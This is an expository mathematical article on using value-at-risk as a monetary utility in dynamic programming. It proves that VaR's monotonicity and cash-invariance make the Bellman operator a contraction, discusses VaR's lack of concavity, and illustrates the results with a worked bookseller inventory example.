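# Value-at-risk as a monetary utility in dynamic programming: monotonicity, cash-invariance and the loss of concavity

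## Value-at-risk, monetary utilities and the Bellman equation

Dynamic programming is a method for solving decision problems with many steps, where each choice changes the choices available later. People use it to control aircraft, route shipping, manage stock and plan savings. Instead of solving one very large planning problem, a computer repeats a small one-step-ahead calculation, the Bellman equation, until the answer settles. The standard version ranks uncertain futures by their average outcome.

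Value-at-risk, like the average, reduces an uncertain outcome to one number. It is a low quantile, such as the level that the outcome falls below in 5% of cases. Banks use it to gauge how much capital they need against losses, and a bank or trader may care more about it than about the average. A few properties of quantiles determine whether the repeated calculation still converges when value-at-risk replaces the average in the Bellman equation, and whether the answer is useful.

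### A decision process and its Bellman equation

The usual model of a decision problem over time is the Markov decision process, which Sargent and Stachurski (2024) describe in *Dynamic Programming* as a loop. The decision maker observes the current state, chooses an action and receives a reward. The next state depends on the current state, the action and usually chance. "Markov" means that the state contains everything about the past that matters for the future.

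A bookseller stocks a single title. The state s is the number of copies on the shelf in the morning. The action a is the number of copies to order, at $6 each, for delivery before opening. Customers arrive in unpredictable numbers and pay $10 a copy. The reward R is the day's takings minus the cost of the order, and the next state S' is the number of copies left over. Money that arrives a day later is worth a little less, so the bookseller multiplies tomorrow's value by a discount factor below 1, β = 1/(1 + r), where r is the interest rate per period.

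Write V(s) for the most that the business can be worth when it starts the day with s copies. The Bellman equation says that this worth is today's reward plus the discounted worth of tomorrow's shelf, averaged over chance, under the best available order:

V(s) = sup over actions a of E[R(a) + β V(S') | s].

Here "sup" means the highest value that any action can reach or approach, and E[· | s] is the average given the current state. If the shop closed on a known date, the bookseller could solve the last day first and work backwards. With no closing date, the unknown V appears on both sides of the equation. The standard approach treats the right-hand side as an operator, the Bellman operator T, which takes any guess f about the value of each state and returns a new guess Tf. A solution is a function that T leaves unchanged. Value iteration searches for one by applying T repeatedly, starting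 from a bounded guess.

One application of T shows how this works. Suppose the shelf is empty, β is 0.8 (far too low for a single day, but it keeps the arithmetic clean), and the current guess is that each leftover copy will be worth $5 tomorrow, hence $4 today. A copy that sells then brings in $4 net, and a copy that stays on the shelf costs $2 net. Let demand take ten equally likely values: 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 6 copies. An order of four copies gives these totals, in dollars:

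−8, −2, 4, 4, 10, 10, 16, 16, 16, 16.

The average is 8.2, and no other order gives a higher average. So T assigns the empty shelf a value of 8.2, and the bookseller orders four copies.

Real problems differ mostly in scale. Sargent and Stachurski point out that a bookseller who holds between 0 and 10 copies of each of 100 titles has 11^100 possible inventories. Most practical work relies on approximation because problems can be this large.

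Now replace the average by some other functional U, a rule that turns an uncertain outcome into one number:

(Tf)(s) = sup over actions a of U[R(a) + β f(S') | s].

*Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (Bäuerle and Glauner, 2020) studies this construction in general, for decision makers who minimise costs. *Deep Bellman Hedging* (Buehler, Murray and Wood, 2022, revised 2024) applies it to hedging a portfolio of derivatives. The state is the portfolio together with the market, the action is a purchase of hedging instruments, and the reward is the change in the portfolio's book value, plus cash received, minus trading costs.

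The operator applies U at every step, so its solution is a nested value, U of U of U and so on. This can differ from the total-return value, which applies U once to the whole discounted sum of rewards. The two values agree when U is the average, and any functional for which they agree is time-consistent.

### Value-at-risk as a quantile

From here on, every outcome X is a gain and every functional is a utility, so higher numbers are better. Results originally stated for losses appear with the sign reversed. Value-at-risk at tail level p, written VaR_p(X), is the largest number z such that the chance of X falling below z is at most p. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) uses the same definition.

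For the four-copy order, VaR_10% is −2. One of the ten outcomes, −8, lies below −2, so the chance of a lower outcome is exactly 10%, which is within the limit. For any larger z, at least two outcomes lie below z, and the chance is at least 20%, which is too much. At p = 5%, no outcome may lie below z, so VaR is −8. At p = 20%, it is 4.

With value-at-risk at 10% as U, the bookseller orders one copy instead of four. An order of one copy loses $2 on the one day without customers and makes $4 on each of the other nine, so its VaR_10% is 4. The VaR_10% is 2 for two copies, 0 for three and −2 for four. T therefore assigns the empty shelf a value of 4.

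With ten discrete outcomes, the 10% quantile is ambiguous in a way it isn't for smooth distributions. Exactly a tenth of the outcomes are at or below any number from −8 up to, but not including, −2, so the quantile could be either −8 or −2. The definition above uses −2, but some authors use −8.

People in finance usually state value-at-risk as a loss, with a confidence level instead of a tail level. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Market risk terminology* defines it as a measure of the worst expected loss over a given horizon at a pre-defined confidence level. A bank that reports a one-day 95% value-at-risk of $1 million expects to lose more than that on at most one day in twenty. Subtracting 95% from 100% gives the tail level, and changing the sign of the loss gives the value, so VaR_5%(X) = −$1 million. Under the bank's convention, the four-copy order has a 90% value-at-risk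 of $2.

Three other functionals serve as comparisons. Mean-volatility subtracts a multiple λ > 0 of the standard deviation from the mean. Entropic utility applies an exponential to the outcome that weights bad results heavily, and more heavily as the risk aversion γ > 0 increases. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which the Basel Committee calls expected shortfall, averages the worst fraction p of outcomes. Recent revisions of the Basel rules replaced value-at-risk with CVaR for setting capital, but banks still test their models by comparing daily results with value-at-risk.

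| Functional U | Formula | Four-copy order |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | E[X] | 8.2 |
| Value-at-risk, p = 10% | largest z with P(X < z) ≤ p | −2 |
| Mean-volatility, λ = 1 | E[X] − λ · (standard deviation of X) | 0.13 |
| Entropic utility, γ = 0.1 | −(1/γ) log E[exp(−γX)] | 4.57 |
| CVaR, p = 10% | (1/p) × integral of VaR_u(X) over u from 0 to p | −8 |

Buehler and colleagues omit the logarithm from the entropic formula. This must be a slip, since without it a position that pays nothing would have a utility of −1/γ instead of 0.

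### Monotone, cash-invariant, concave

A functional U is monotone if U(X) is at least U(Y) whenever X is at least Y in every outcome. Without this property, U could fall when the bookseller accepts a supplier's rebate that pays out on some days and costs nothing on the rest, which would make U a poor guide to decisions.

Cash-invariance means that U(X + c) = U(X) + c for any sum c that is already known. Known money carries no risk, so it should count at face value, and U is then measured in dollars. Cheridito, Delbaen and Kupper (2004), in *Dynamic Monetary Risk Measures for Bounded Discrete-Time Processes*, treat the negative of U as the smallest amount of cash that makes a position acceptable, and adding cash to the position lowers that requirement dollar for dollar. In a Bellman equation, "already known" means known in the current state, so c may differ from state to state. Buehler and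 colleagues infer from cash-invariance that the best action does not depend on how much money the decision maker already has.

Concavity rewards diversification. A utility U is concave if U(αX + (1 − α)Y) is at least αU(X) + (1 − α)U(Y) for any positions X and Y and any weight α between 0 and 1, so spreading money over two investments never scores worse than the weighted average of the two. Delbaen, Bellini and colleagues (2014), in *Risk Measures with the CxLS property*, give an equivalent condition for functionals that are monotone and cash-invariant and give zero to a position that pays nothing. If a position is called acceptable when its utility is at least zero, then U is concave exactly when every mixture of two acceptable positions is also acceptable.

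A fourth property, positive homogeneity, matters whenever the discount factor has to move in or out of U. A functional is positively homogeneous if multiplying a position by n ≥ 0 multiplies its utility by n. Value-at-risk, mean-volatility and CVaR have this property, but entropic utility does not. Buehler and colleagues consider it unnatural because they would expect risk to grow faster than position size.

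Value-at-risk is monotone, cash-invariant and positively homogeneous, but not concave. Mean-volatility is concave but not monotone, while entropic utility and CVaR are monotone, cash-invariant and concave.

### Two meanings of "monetary utility"

Definitions of a monetary utility differ on whether it must be concave. Buehler and colleagues call U a monetary utility if U(0) = 0 and U is monotone, cash-invariant and concave. Ghossoub and Zhu (2024) also include concavity when they describe the class in *Efficiency in Pure-Exchange Economies with Risk-Averse Monetary Utilities*. Cheridito and colleagues leave it out and use the term "concave monetary utility functional" when they require it, as do Delbaen and colleagues. Bäuerle and Glauner, who work with losses, call a risk measure monetary if it is monotone and cash-invariant, and report a consensus that any risk measure needs at least these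 two properties.

Value-at-risk is therefore a monetary utility under only some of these definitions. From here on, "monetary utility" has the wider meaning of a monotone, cash-invariant U with U(0) = 0, and concavity is stated separately. Mean-volatility is not monotone, so it is not a monetary utility under either definition.

### The remark that poses the question

Buehler and colleagues prove that their Bellman equation has a unique finite solution. They state the theorem for optimized certainty equivalents, a family of functionals of the form

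U(X) = sup over numbers y of E[u(X + y)] − y,

where u is an increasing, concave function with u(0) = 0 and slope 1 at zero. The average, entropic utility and CVaR all belong to this family. Value-at-risk does not, because every member is concave. The theorem also requires finite rewards, meaning that no state offers actions whose immediate reward has unlimited utility.

Directly after the theorem, they remark that the proof uses only monotonicity and cash-invariance, so it applies to value-at-risk but not to mean-volatility or mean-variance. They recommend value-at-risk as a good alternative to mean-volatility with a similar interpretation, "as long as VaR's lack of concavity is not a concern".

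The similarity between VaR and mean-volatility is clearest when X is normally distributed. VaR_5% is then the mean minus about 1.64 standard deviations, which is mean-volatility with λ = 1.64. A trader used to mean-volatility could switch to VaR with little change on an ordinary day, but the two measures can differ when X is not normal.

According to the remark, the Bellman equation with value-at-risk has exactly one bounded solution, and value iteration converges to it from any bounded starting guess. The same argument does not establish this for mean-volatility, a popular objective in practice. Value iteration might still converge for mean-volatility, and showing that it fails would take a counterexample.

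Without concavity, U can score a diversified position below the average of its parts, and the maximisation inside the "sup" can have several local maxima. A unique solution to the Bellman equation prevents neither problem, since that solution may still favour concentrated bets. Buehler and colleagues do not say when the lack of concavity should be a concern, or how serious it is compared with the drawbacks of an objective that is concave but not monotone.

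## Why a quantile is monotone and cash-invariant

Buehler and colleagues' remark relies on value-at-risk being monotone and cash-invariant, and both properties follow from its definition in a few lines. We call a number z a floor for X at level p if P(X < z) is at most p. Then VaR_p(X) is the highest floor. A highest floor always exists. For example, if X takes the value 4 with positive probability, P(X < z) jumps only once z has passed 4, so if every number just below 4 is a floor, 4 is one too.

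### The two proofs

Suppose X is at least Y in every outcome. Whenever X falls below z, Y does too, so P(X < z) is at most P(Y < z). Every floor for Y is therefore a floor for X, and the highest floor for X is at least as high as Y's, which proves monotonicity.

To show cash-invariance, let c be a known sum. The position X + c falls below z exactly when X falls below z − c, so z is a floor for X + c exactly when z − c is a floor for X. Adding c therefore raises every floor by c, including the highest, which gives VaR_p(X + c) = VaR_p(X) + c. A position that pays nothing has 0 as its highest floor for any p below 1, so VaR_p(0) = 0. Together with monotonicity and cash-invariance, this makes value-at-risk a monetary utility in the wider sense.

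The bookseller's four-copy order has a VaR_10% of −2. If the bookseller also rents out the shop window for a guaranteed $5, VaR_10% rises to 3. If instead the supplier refunds $3 on days without customers, the worst total improves from −8 to −5, but VaR_10% stays at −2. Monotonicity guarantees only that an improvement never lowers VaR_10%.

Neither proof uses an average or assumes anything about the shape of the distribution, so both hold even when the tails are too heavy for an average to exist and mean-volatility is undefined. With small changes, they also work for the lower quantile, the alternative convention that gives −8 for the four-copy order.

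### Cash that depends on today's state

In a Bellman equation, the decision maker applies U again in every state, using what is known there. Conditional value-at-risk here (not CVaR) is the highest floor of the distribution of X given today's information. *Time consistency of dynamic risk measures and dynamic performance measures* (2023) shows that it can be computed separately for each possible state of that information. The added sum c therefore only has to be constant within each state, and the proof above applies to each one. *Dynamic risk measures* (2010) states cash-invariance for any bounded amount known at the time of the assessment, and traces the word "monetary" to this property.

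Suppose the bookseller pays a storage fee of 50 cents each morning for every copy on the shelf. The fee depends on the state, but the bookseller knows it before ordering, so with three copies on the shelf it lowers the value by exactly $1.50. The bookseller also knows the cost of an order once it is chosen. Four copies cost $24, and the rest of the total (takings plus the discounted value of leftovers) has a VaR_10% of 22, so the VaR_10% of the total is again 22 − 24 = −2.

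Bäuerle and Glauner use this step to take the current cost out of the recursion whenever it does not depend on the next state. Liu, de Castro and Galvao (2026), in *A Smoothed GMM for Dynamic Quantile Preferences Estimation*, write their Bellman equation this way from the start:

V(s) = sup over actions a of R(s, a) + β VaR_p[V(S') | s].

An uncertain amount cannot be moved outside the VaR in the same way. For the four-copy order, the takings alone have a VaR_10% of 10 and the leftovers alone have a VaR_10% of 0. Adding these to the −24 gives −14 instead of −2, because the days with the lowest takings are also the days with the most leftovers.

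Monotonicity and conditional cash-invariance together imply that the value in one state depends only on what can happen from that state, a property that *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) calls locality. To see why, suppose that X and Y agree whenever the shelf is empty this morning and otherwise differ by at most M. Let c be 0 if the shelf is empty and M if it isn't. The bookseller knows c today, and X is at most Y + c everywhere, so U(X) is at most U(Y) + c. When the shelf is empty, c is 0, so U(X) is at most U(Y), and swapping X and Y gives equality. Locality allows the Bellman equation to treat states one at a time.

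### Scaling, and dependence on the distribution alone

VaR_p is also positively homogeneous. For n > 0, nX falls below nz exactly when X falls below z, so multiplying X by n multiplies every floor by n. For n = 0, the property reduces to VaR_p(0) = 0. Positive homogeneity allows the discount factor β to move outside the quantile in the equation above.

Multiplying by a negative number swaps the two ends of the distribution. *Quantiles Equivariance* (Hosseini, 2010) shows that VaR_p(−X) is minus the lower quantile of X at level 1 − p. VaR_5% is therefore minus the bank's 95% loss figure, provided that figure is the lower quantile of the loss.

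Value-at-risk also depends only on the distribution of X, since its definition uses X only through the probabilities P(X < z). Two bets on one toss of a fair coin, one paying $10 on heads and the other $10 on tails, therefore have the same value-at-risk at every level, and at 10% it is 0. The value-at-risk of a sum, however, depends on the joint distribution of its terms. The two bets together pay $10 for certain, so their VaR_10% is 10, while two copies of the heads bet pay $20 or nothing, so their VaR_10% is 0.

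### Increasing functions pass through a quantile

Adding cash and multiplying by n ≥ 0 are both increasing functions of the outcome, and value-at-risk commutes with a far larger class:

VaR_p(h(X)) = h(VaR_p(X))

for every h that never decreases and is right-continuous, meaning that if h jumps at a point, its value at that point is the one after the jump. Hosseini proves this, and a short version of the argument uses floors. Write q for VaR_p(X).

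- h(q) is a floor for h(X). If h(X) falls below h(q), then X must be below q, which happens with chance at most p.
- No higher number y is a floor. Because h is right-continuous, some x above q still has h(x) < y. Whenever X is below x, h(X) is below y, and X is below x with chance greater than p.

With an order of a copies and D customers, the bookseller's total is 6 × min(D, a) − 2a dollars. This is an increasing function of D, so we can find its value-at-risk by putting the value-at-risk of D into the formula, without listing the ten outcomes. The VaR_10% of D is 1, so the total for four copies has a value-at-risk of 6 × 1 − 8 = −2. The same substitution does not work for an average. Average demand is 3, which gives 10 in the formula, but the true average total is 8.2. When a problem has a single source of chance, substituting the value-at-risk can reduce the choice of the best action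 to a deterministic problem.

Some restriction on jumps is unavoidable, because no functional defined on all bounded outcomes commutes with every increasing function (Fadina, Liu and Wang, 2022, *One axiom to rule them all*). Suppose X has a continuous distribution and a functional assigns it the value R(X). A contract that pays $1 if X reaches R(X) and a contract that pays $1 only if X exceeds R(X) pay the same amount with probability one, so they must have the same value. But if the functional commuted with both payoffs, the first contract would have a value of 1 and the second a value of 0. Value-at-risk commutes with the first payoff, which is right-continuous, but not with the second.

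### Outcomes that rise and fall together

Two outcomes are comonotone if both are increasing functions of the same random variable. Value-at-risk is additive for such pairs: VaR_p(X + Y) = VaR_p(X) + VaR_p(Y).

The proof uses one of the equivalent definitions of comonotonicity listed in Glauner (2020), *Robust and Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes with Applications to Dynamic Optimal Reinsurance*. By that definition, a comonotone pair X and Y can be generated by drawing a single number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and taking the u-quantile of each. The sum is then h(u) = VaR_u(X) + VaR_u(Y). Since h is increasing and right-continuous, and the p-quantile of a uniform draw is p, the commutation rule gives VaR_p(X + Y) = h(p) = VaR_p(X) + VaR_p(Y).

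For example, suppose the bookseller also sells every customer a coffee at a profit of $1. The coffee profit has a VaR_10% of 1, and adding this to the −2 from the four-copy order gives −1, which matches a direct count of the ten outcomes. If coffee sales instead rose as book sales fell, with a profit of 6 − D dollars, their VaR_10% would still be 1, but the combined VaR_10% would be 3, more than the sum of the separate values. In other cases the combined value is less than the sum, so value-at-risk is not concave.

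Bäuerle and Glauner obtain all these properties another way, by treating value-at-risk as a distortion risk measure. Such a measure computes an average after applying an increasing function g from [0, 1] to [0, 1] to each probability P(X > x). For value-at-risk in terms of gains, g equals 1 for probabilities of at least 1 − p and 0 below that. Every distortion risk measure is monotone, cash-invariant, positively homogeneous and additive for comonotone outcomes, and depends only on the distribution of X.

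### Gaps, jumps and the choice of quantile

The lower quantile at level p is the smallest x for which P(X ≤ x) is at least p. It never exceeds the upper quantile, and Hosseini notes that X has probability zero of falling strictly between them. The two quantiles differ only if the distribution has a gap exactly at level p. For the four-copy order this happens at 10%, 20%, 40% and 60%, and at any other level they are equal.

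Choosing p = 11% would remove the ambiguity, but value-at-risk could still jump when probabilities change slightly. Suppose the chance of a day without customers rises from 10% to 10.1%, and the chance of exactly one customer falls from 10% to 9.9%. The average total of the four-copy order drops by 0.6 cents, but its VaR_10% drops by $6, from −2 to −8. The value of ordering one copy falls from 4 to −2, so the best decision is now to order nothing. At p = 11%, the same jump occurs when the chance of a day without customers passes 11%.

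This matters in practice because people usually estimate these probabilities. If the true chance of an empty day is 10% and a computer simulates 1,000 days, more than 100 will be empty nearly half of the time, and the estimated VaR_10% will then be −8.

The jumps do obey one rule. Bäuerle and Glauner prove that value-at-risk has the Fatou property, which they were surprised to find nobody had checked. Their statement is for losses and the lower quantile: if a sequence of losses X_n converges to X with probability one, and a single random variable with finite moments bounds them all, then the limit of the risks is never below the risk of X. In terms of gains and the upper quantile, the inequality turns round:

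lim sup VaR_p(X_n) ≤ VaR_p(X).

In other words, value-at-risk is upper semicontinuous. Its value can jump up at the limit but not down. For the proof, let z be any number below the left-hand side. Then z is a floor for infinitely many of the X_n. If X is below z, then X_n is eventually below z, so P(X < z) cannot exceed p, and z is a floor for X too.

An upper semicontinuous objective on a compact set of actions always has a maximiser, and Glauner gives the version that dynamic programming needs, where the set of actions varies with the state. Without upper semicontinuity, a best action may not exist. Suppose a shipper earns $10 on a parcel and can save up to $1 with thinner packaging. Saving *a* dollars makes the chance of a breakage 5% + 5% × *a*, and a breakage costs $8. For *a* below 1, the chance of a breakage is under 10%, and both 10% quantiles equal 10 + *a*. At *a* = 1 the chance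 is exactly 10%. The upper quantile is then 11, so a shipper who maximises it should save the full dollar. The lower quantile rises towards 11 as *a* approaches 1 but drops to 3 at *a* = 1, so a shipper who maximises it has no best packaging.

### Deriving quantiles from axioms

So far we have started from value-at-risk and derived its properties. Economists have also worked in the other direction, asking which assumptions about a decision maker lead to a quantile.

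In *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (working paper 1986, published version 1988), Manski proposed a person who maximises a quantile of utility, such as the median, instead of its average. Manski offered no axioms, but showed that this person's ranking of actions does not change if an increasing function rescales utility. The paper states this for every strictly increasing function, which is slightly too strong, though the result does hold for continuous ones. A counterexample that Hosseini gave to the same claim in quantile regression textbooks also applies here. Let utility be uniform between 0 and 1, and add 5 to every utility of at least 1/2. The lower median stays at 1/2, but a certain utility of 1/2 becomes 5.5, so a person who was indifferent between the two now prefers the certain one.

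Manski also noted that a quantile maximiser never prefers a dominated action to the one that dominates it, but may be indifferent between them, as with the supplier's refund that left VaR_10% at −2. His remedy is to break ties with a second criterion.

Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, gives a set of axioms for quantile maximization. They start from a person's preferences between uncertain prospects and assume no probabilities. The central axiom is that every prospect has a pivotal event. Outcomes elsewhere can change without affecting the person's preferences, as long as those better than the pivotal outcome do not become worse than it, and those worse do not become better. For the four-copy order at 10%, the pivotal event under the upper quantile is the day with one customer, so changing the −8 to −8,000, or the 16s to 16,000s, does not affect the person's preferences.

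Together with four other axioms, this implies that the person behaves like a quantile maximiser with a unique level between 0 and 1. If the level is strictly between 0 and 1, the person's subjective probabilities are also unique. At level 0 the person considers only the worst case, and at level 1 only the best. Rostek advises against using the model when the spread of outcomes matters.

Other characterisations take probabilities as given and use commutation as the axiom. *An Axiomatization of Quantiles on the Domain of Distribution Functions* (Chambers, 2009) shows that quantiles are the only functionals of a distribution that commute with strictly increasing continuous functions, respect dominance and satisfy a one-sided continuity condition. Fadina and colleagues need only one axiom. They show that if a functional depends only on the distribution and commutes with every continuous non-decreasing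 function, it is a lower or an upper quantile. If it also commutes with every right-continuous non-decreasing function, it is an upper quantile, which is value-at-risk as defined here. Monotonicity need not be assumed, because it follows from commutation. In the simplest case, where h(x) is at least x for every x, U(h(X)) = h(U(X)), which is at least U(X). Extending this to arbitrary pairs of outcomes is the hard part of their proof. *Quantiles under ambiguity and risk sharing* (2024) generalises the result to beliefs that do not add up like ordinary probabilities.

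The commutation property also means that, in a single decision, replacing dollars by a concave utility of dollars does not change a quantile maximiser's choice, so only the level p can represent the attitude to risk. Over several periods the utility function matters again, because the Bellman equation adds rewards from different dates, and applying the utility function to each reward changes the sum. Liu and colleagues treat this as an advantage. In their model, p measures the attitude to risk, while the utility function alone determines how readily people shift spending between periods. Estimating the two jointly from US consumption data, they find slight risk aversion and an elasticity of substitution between periods a little below one.

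## How the two properties make value iteration converge

Value iteration usually starts from a poor guess, so it is useful only if applying T brings any guess closer to the solution. The proof shows that T shrinks the gap between any two bounded guesses f and g. This gap, written ‖f − g‖, is the largest difference between them in any state.

### The proof, step by step

Write d for the gap ‖f − g‖.

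1. By the definition of d, f is at most g + d in every state.
2. Fix today's state s and an action a. Whatever happens, R + βf(S') is at most R + βg(S') + βd.
3. U is monotone, so U[R + βf(S') | s] is at most U[R + βg(S') + βd | s].
4. The sum βd is known today, so by cash-invariance the right-hand side equals U[R + βg(S') | s] + βd.
5. No action gives U[R + βg(S') | s] a value above (Tg)(s). The left-hand side is therefore at most (Tg)(s) + βd for every action, which means that (Tf)(s) ≤ (Tg)(s) + βd.

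Swapping f and g gives (Tg)(s) ≤ (Tf)(s) + βd. Together, the two inequalities hold in every state, so

‖Tf − Tg‖ ≤ β‖f − g‖.

An operator with this property is a contraction. Monotonicity is used only in step 3 and cash-invariance only in step 4. The discount is used in step 2, where β multiplies tomorrow's value and therefore the gap. With β = 1, the same steps show only that the gap does not grow. Buehler and colleagues let the discount factor vary with the state of the market, and the operator is still a contraction as long as the factor never exceeds some fixed number below 1. That assumption rules out periods of zero or negative interest rates.

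The proof does not require U to be concave, positively homogeneous or smooth, or to depend only on the distribution of the outcome. For mean-volatility, the proof fails at step 3 because that objective is not monotone.

Kopa and Šmíd (2022), in *Contractivity of Bellman Operator in Risk Averse Dynamic Programming with Infinite Horizon*, prove the same inequality under stronger assumptions than it needs. They consider coherent risk measures, such as CVaR, which are monotone, cash-invariant, positively homogeneous and concave when stated as utilities. Their proof uses the representation of such a measure as the worst average over a set of alternative probability distributions. Value-at-risk is not concave, so it has no such representation and their proof does not cover it, but the inequality still holds.

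The bookseller's problem shows how the gap between two guesses shrinks. Suppose that the shelf holds at most six copies, β is 0.8 and U is VaR_10%. One guess values each copy on tomorrow's shelf at $5 and another values it at $2.50, so the largest gap between them is $15, on a full shelf. The VaR_10% of demand is one copy, so we can apply T as if exactly one customer comes. With s ≥ 1 copies on the shelf, it is best to order none, and the first guess then gives 10 + 4(s − 1) dollars while the second gives 10 + 2(s − 1). For an empty shelf, both give $4. The largest gap is now $10, below the guaranteed limit of 0.8 × 15 = $12.

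### From a shrinking gap to a unique solution

Value iteration converges by Banach's fixed-point theorem, because T is a contraction. Let f₀ be the starting guess, f₁ = Tf₀, f₂ = Tf₁ and so on. Each change is at most β times the previous one, so the change from fₙ to fₙ₊₁ is at most βⁿ‖f₁ − f₀‖. The sum of the remaining changes goes to zero as n grows, so the guesses converge to a bounded function V. TV = V because both are limits of the same sequence.

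V is the only bounded fixed point of T. If W is also a bounded fixed point, then ‖V − W‖ = ‖TV − TW‖ ≤ β‖V − W‖, and since β < 1, W must equal V.

For the bookseller with VaR_10%, the solution is V(s) = 50 − 30 × 0.8^s. The bookseller sells the existing stock one copy a day, then orders one copy each morning at a profit of $4. An empty shelf is therefore worth 4/(1 − 0.8) = $20. Starting from zero, value iteration gives the empty shelf a value of $4, $7.20 and $9.76 in the first three rounds. After n rounds, the value is 20 × 0.8ⁿ dollars too low.

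### Blackwell's two conditions

In 1965 the statistician David Blackwell gave two conditions on an operator that together make it a contraction on bounded functions:

- Monotonicity: if f is at most g in every state, then Tf is at most Tg in every state.
- Discounting: adding a constant c ≥ 0 to f raises Tf by at most βc, for some β below 1.

A monotone U satisfies Blackwell's first condition, and a cash-invariant U satisfies the second with equality. Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, prove this correspondence in a different setting, where the decision maker does not know the transition probabilities and applies the risk measure to that uncertainty. Blackwell's second condition is only an inequality, so the proof would also work for a monotone utility that rises by at most a dollar when a sure dollar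 is added.

Some popular models in economics, such as those with Epstein–Zin preferences, are not contractions. These preferences separate a person's attitude to risk from their willingness to shift consumption between periods. For such models, Ren and Stachurski (2020), in *Dynamic Programming with Recursive Preferences*, keep monotonicity and replace contraction with convexity. In a maximisation problem, convexity means that a mixture of two guesses about the future must be worth at most the same mixture of their separate values. With a further condition on the upper bound for values, they obtain a unique solution and convergence at a geometric rate. Value-at-risk is neither convex nor concave, so this method does not apply to it, but cash-invariance makes the method unnecessary when the discount factor is below 1.

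### How many iterations are enough

The sum of the remaining changes gives an error bound, which Kopa and Šmíd state as

‖fₙ − V‖ ≤ βⁿ/(1 − β) × ‖f₁ − f₀‖.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, β is 0.95 and the starting guess is zero. By monotonicity, cash-invariance and U(0) = 0, the utility of a reward between 0 and 1 is also between 0 and 1, so the first iteration changes the guess by at most 1. The error after n iterations is then at most 20 × 0.95ⁿ. This bound is 0.0101 after 148 iterations and 0.0096 after 149, so 149 iterations guarantee an error below 0.01.

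The bound does not depend on the number of states, the tail level p or the shape of the distributions. Value-at-risk therefore needs no more iterations than the average for the same guarantee, although computing a quantile for each action may take longer than computing a mean. The number of iterations rises sharply as the discount factor approaches 1. The same guarantee takes 917 iterations with β = 0.99 and about 65,600 with β = 0.9998, which corresponds to daily decisions at an interest rate of about 5% a year.

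A program can stop when two successive guesses are close, as in the algorithm that Kopa and Šmíd describe. The remaining error can be up to β/(1 − β) times the last change. At β = 0.95 that factor is 19, so stopping when the guesses differ by 0.01 guarantees only an error below 0.19. To guarantee an error below 0.01, the program has to continue until the last change is about 0.0005.

### Acting on an approximate value

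The decision maker needs good actions as well as good values. Suppose f is within ε of V in every state, and the decision maker always takes the action that looks best under f. Let W be the nested value of doing this forever. How far below V can W be?

Write T_π for the operator that follows this rule instead of searching for the best action. Steps 1 to 4 of the proof apply to T_π as well, so it is a contraction, and W is its solution. The rule is the best one for f, so T_πf = Tf. The loss therefore satisfies

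‖V − W‖ ≤ ‖TV − Tf‖ + ‖T_πf − T_πW‖ ≤ βε + β(ε + ‖V − W‖),

and rearranging gives ‖V − W‖ ≤ 2βε/(1 − β).

At β = 0.95 the loss can be up to 38 times the error in f. After the 149 iterations above, the loss is at most about 0.36, and guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.01 takes 220 iterations. If the search for the best action also falls short by up to η in each state, this adds at most η/(1 − β) to the loss.

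Benyamine and colleagues give a bound of the same form for value iteration. They assume that the objective satisfies its Bellman equation, which the nested value does by construction. They also analyse policy iteration, which computes the exact value of the current rule and then switches to the best rule for that value. Each round multiplies the loss by at most β. This argument also uses only monotonicity and the contraction, so it holds for value-at-risk.

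These are worst-case figures. In the bookseller's problem, the starting guess of zero already gives the right rule, which is to order one copy if the shelf is empty and none otherwise. But the value of the empty shelf takes 35 rounds to come within a cent of $20.

### The hedging theorem and its conditions

Buehler and colleagues prove their theorem with the same argument, which is why it extends from their concave utilities to value-at-risk.

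Their condition of finite rewards bounds T0, the result of applying T to a guess of zero, in each state separately, but the proof needs a single bound on the absolute value of T0 that holds in every state. Otherwise T can turn a bounded guess into an unbounded one.

A counter that pays its current reading s each period and then doubles it shows the difference. There is no chance and no choice, so every monetary utility gives the same equation. With β = 0.8 it is

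V(s) = s + 0.8 V(2s).

T0 is s, which is finite in every state, but value iteration from zero gives s × (1 + 1.6 + 1.6² + …), which grows without limit. The equation still has a finite solution, V(s) = −5s/3, but this solution assigns a negative value to a counter that never gives a negative reward.

Uniqueness also depends on the restriction to bounded functions. If the counter pays nothing, the equation becomes V(s) = 0.8 V(2s). Its only bounded solution is zero, but V(s) = s^k with k ≈ 0.32 also solves it, because doubling s multiplies V by 1.25. Buehler and colleagues say they give the proof for bounded value functions, and refer to a 2003 paper by Rincón-Zapatero and Rodríguez-Palmero for the unbounded case.

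The distinction matters for hedging because the portfolio is part of the state, and the reward includes the day's profit or loss on all of it. Buehler and colleagues suggest limiting trade size to keep rewards finite, since unlimited positions can have infinite value. This works for each portfolio separately, but if trades are small compared with the portfolio, doubling the portfolio roughly doubles the value-at-risk of the day's result. T0 therefore has no single bound for all portfolios unless the model also caps portfolio size.

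Value-at-risk has an advantage over some concave utilities in handling large losses, because for p strictly between 0 and 1 it is finite for every outcome, however heavy the tails. Entropic utility can be minus infinity, and Buehler and colleagues give the example of an unhedgeable short position in a stock that follows the Black–Scholes model.

### Bounded rewards: any monetary utility

With bounded rewards, T0 is bounded, which completes the proof. Bäuerle and Glauner add that the solution is the best nested value any policy can reach, and that a single decision rule, used in every period, attains it. They prove this for every monetary measure with the Fatou property, which value-at-risk has, assuming that the available actions form a compact set and that transitions and costs vary regularly with the state and action. The Fatou property then ensures that a best action exists in each state.

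Shen, Stannat and Obermayer (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Control Processes*, start from a similarly wide class of risk maps, which assign a monetary measure to each state. They deliberately leave out concavity, because people who gamble may avoid risk in some situations and seek it in others. They also show that different states may use different risk maps. For example, a trader could use VaR_5% when close to a loss limit and the median otherwise, and value iteration would still converge, since the proof compares f and g one state at a time.

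To guarantee that a best action exists, they require the risk map to vary continuously with the action, but value-at-risk is a quantile and can jump, as it does for the shipper's packaging. The semicontinuity in Bäuerle and Glauner's result allows such jumps.

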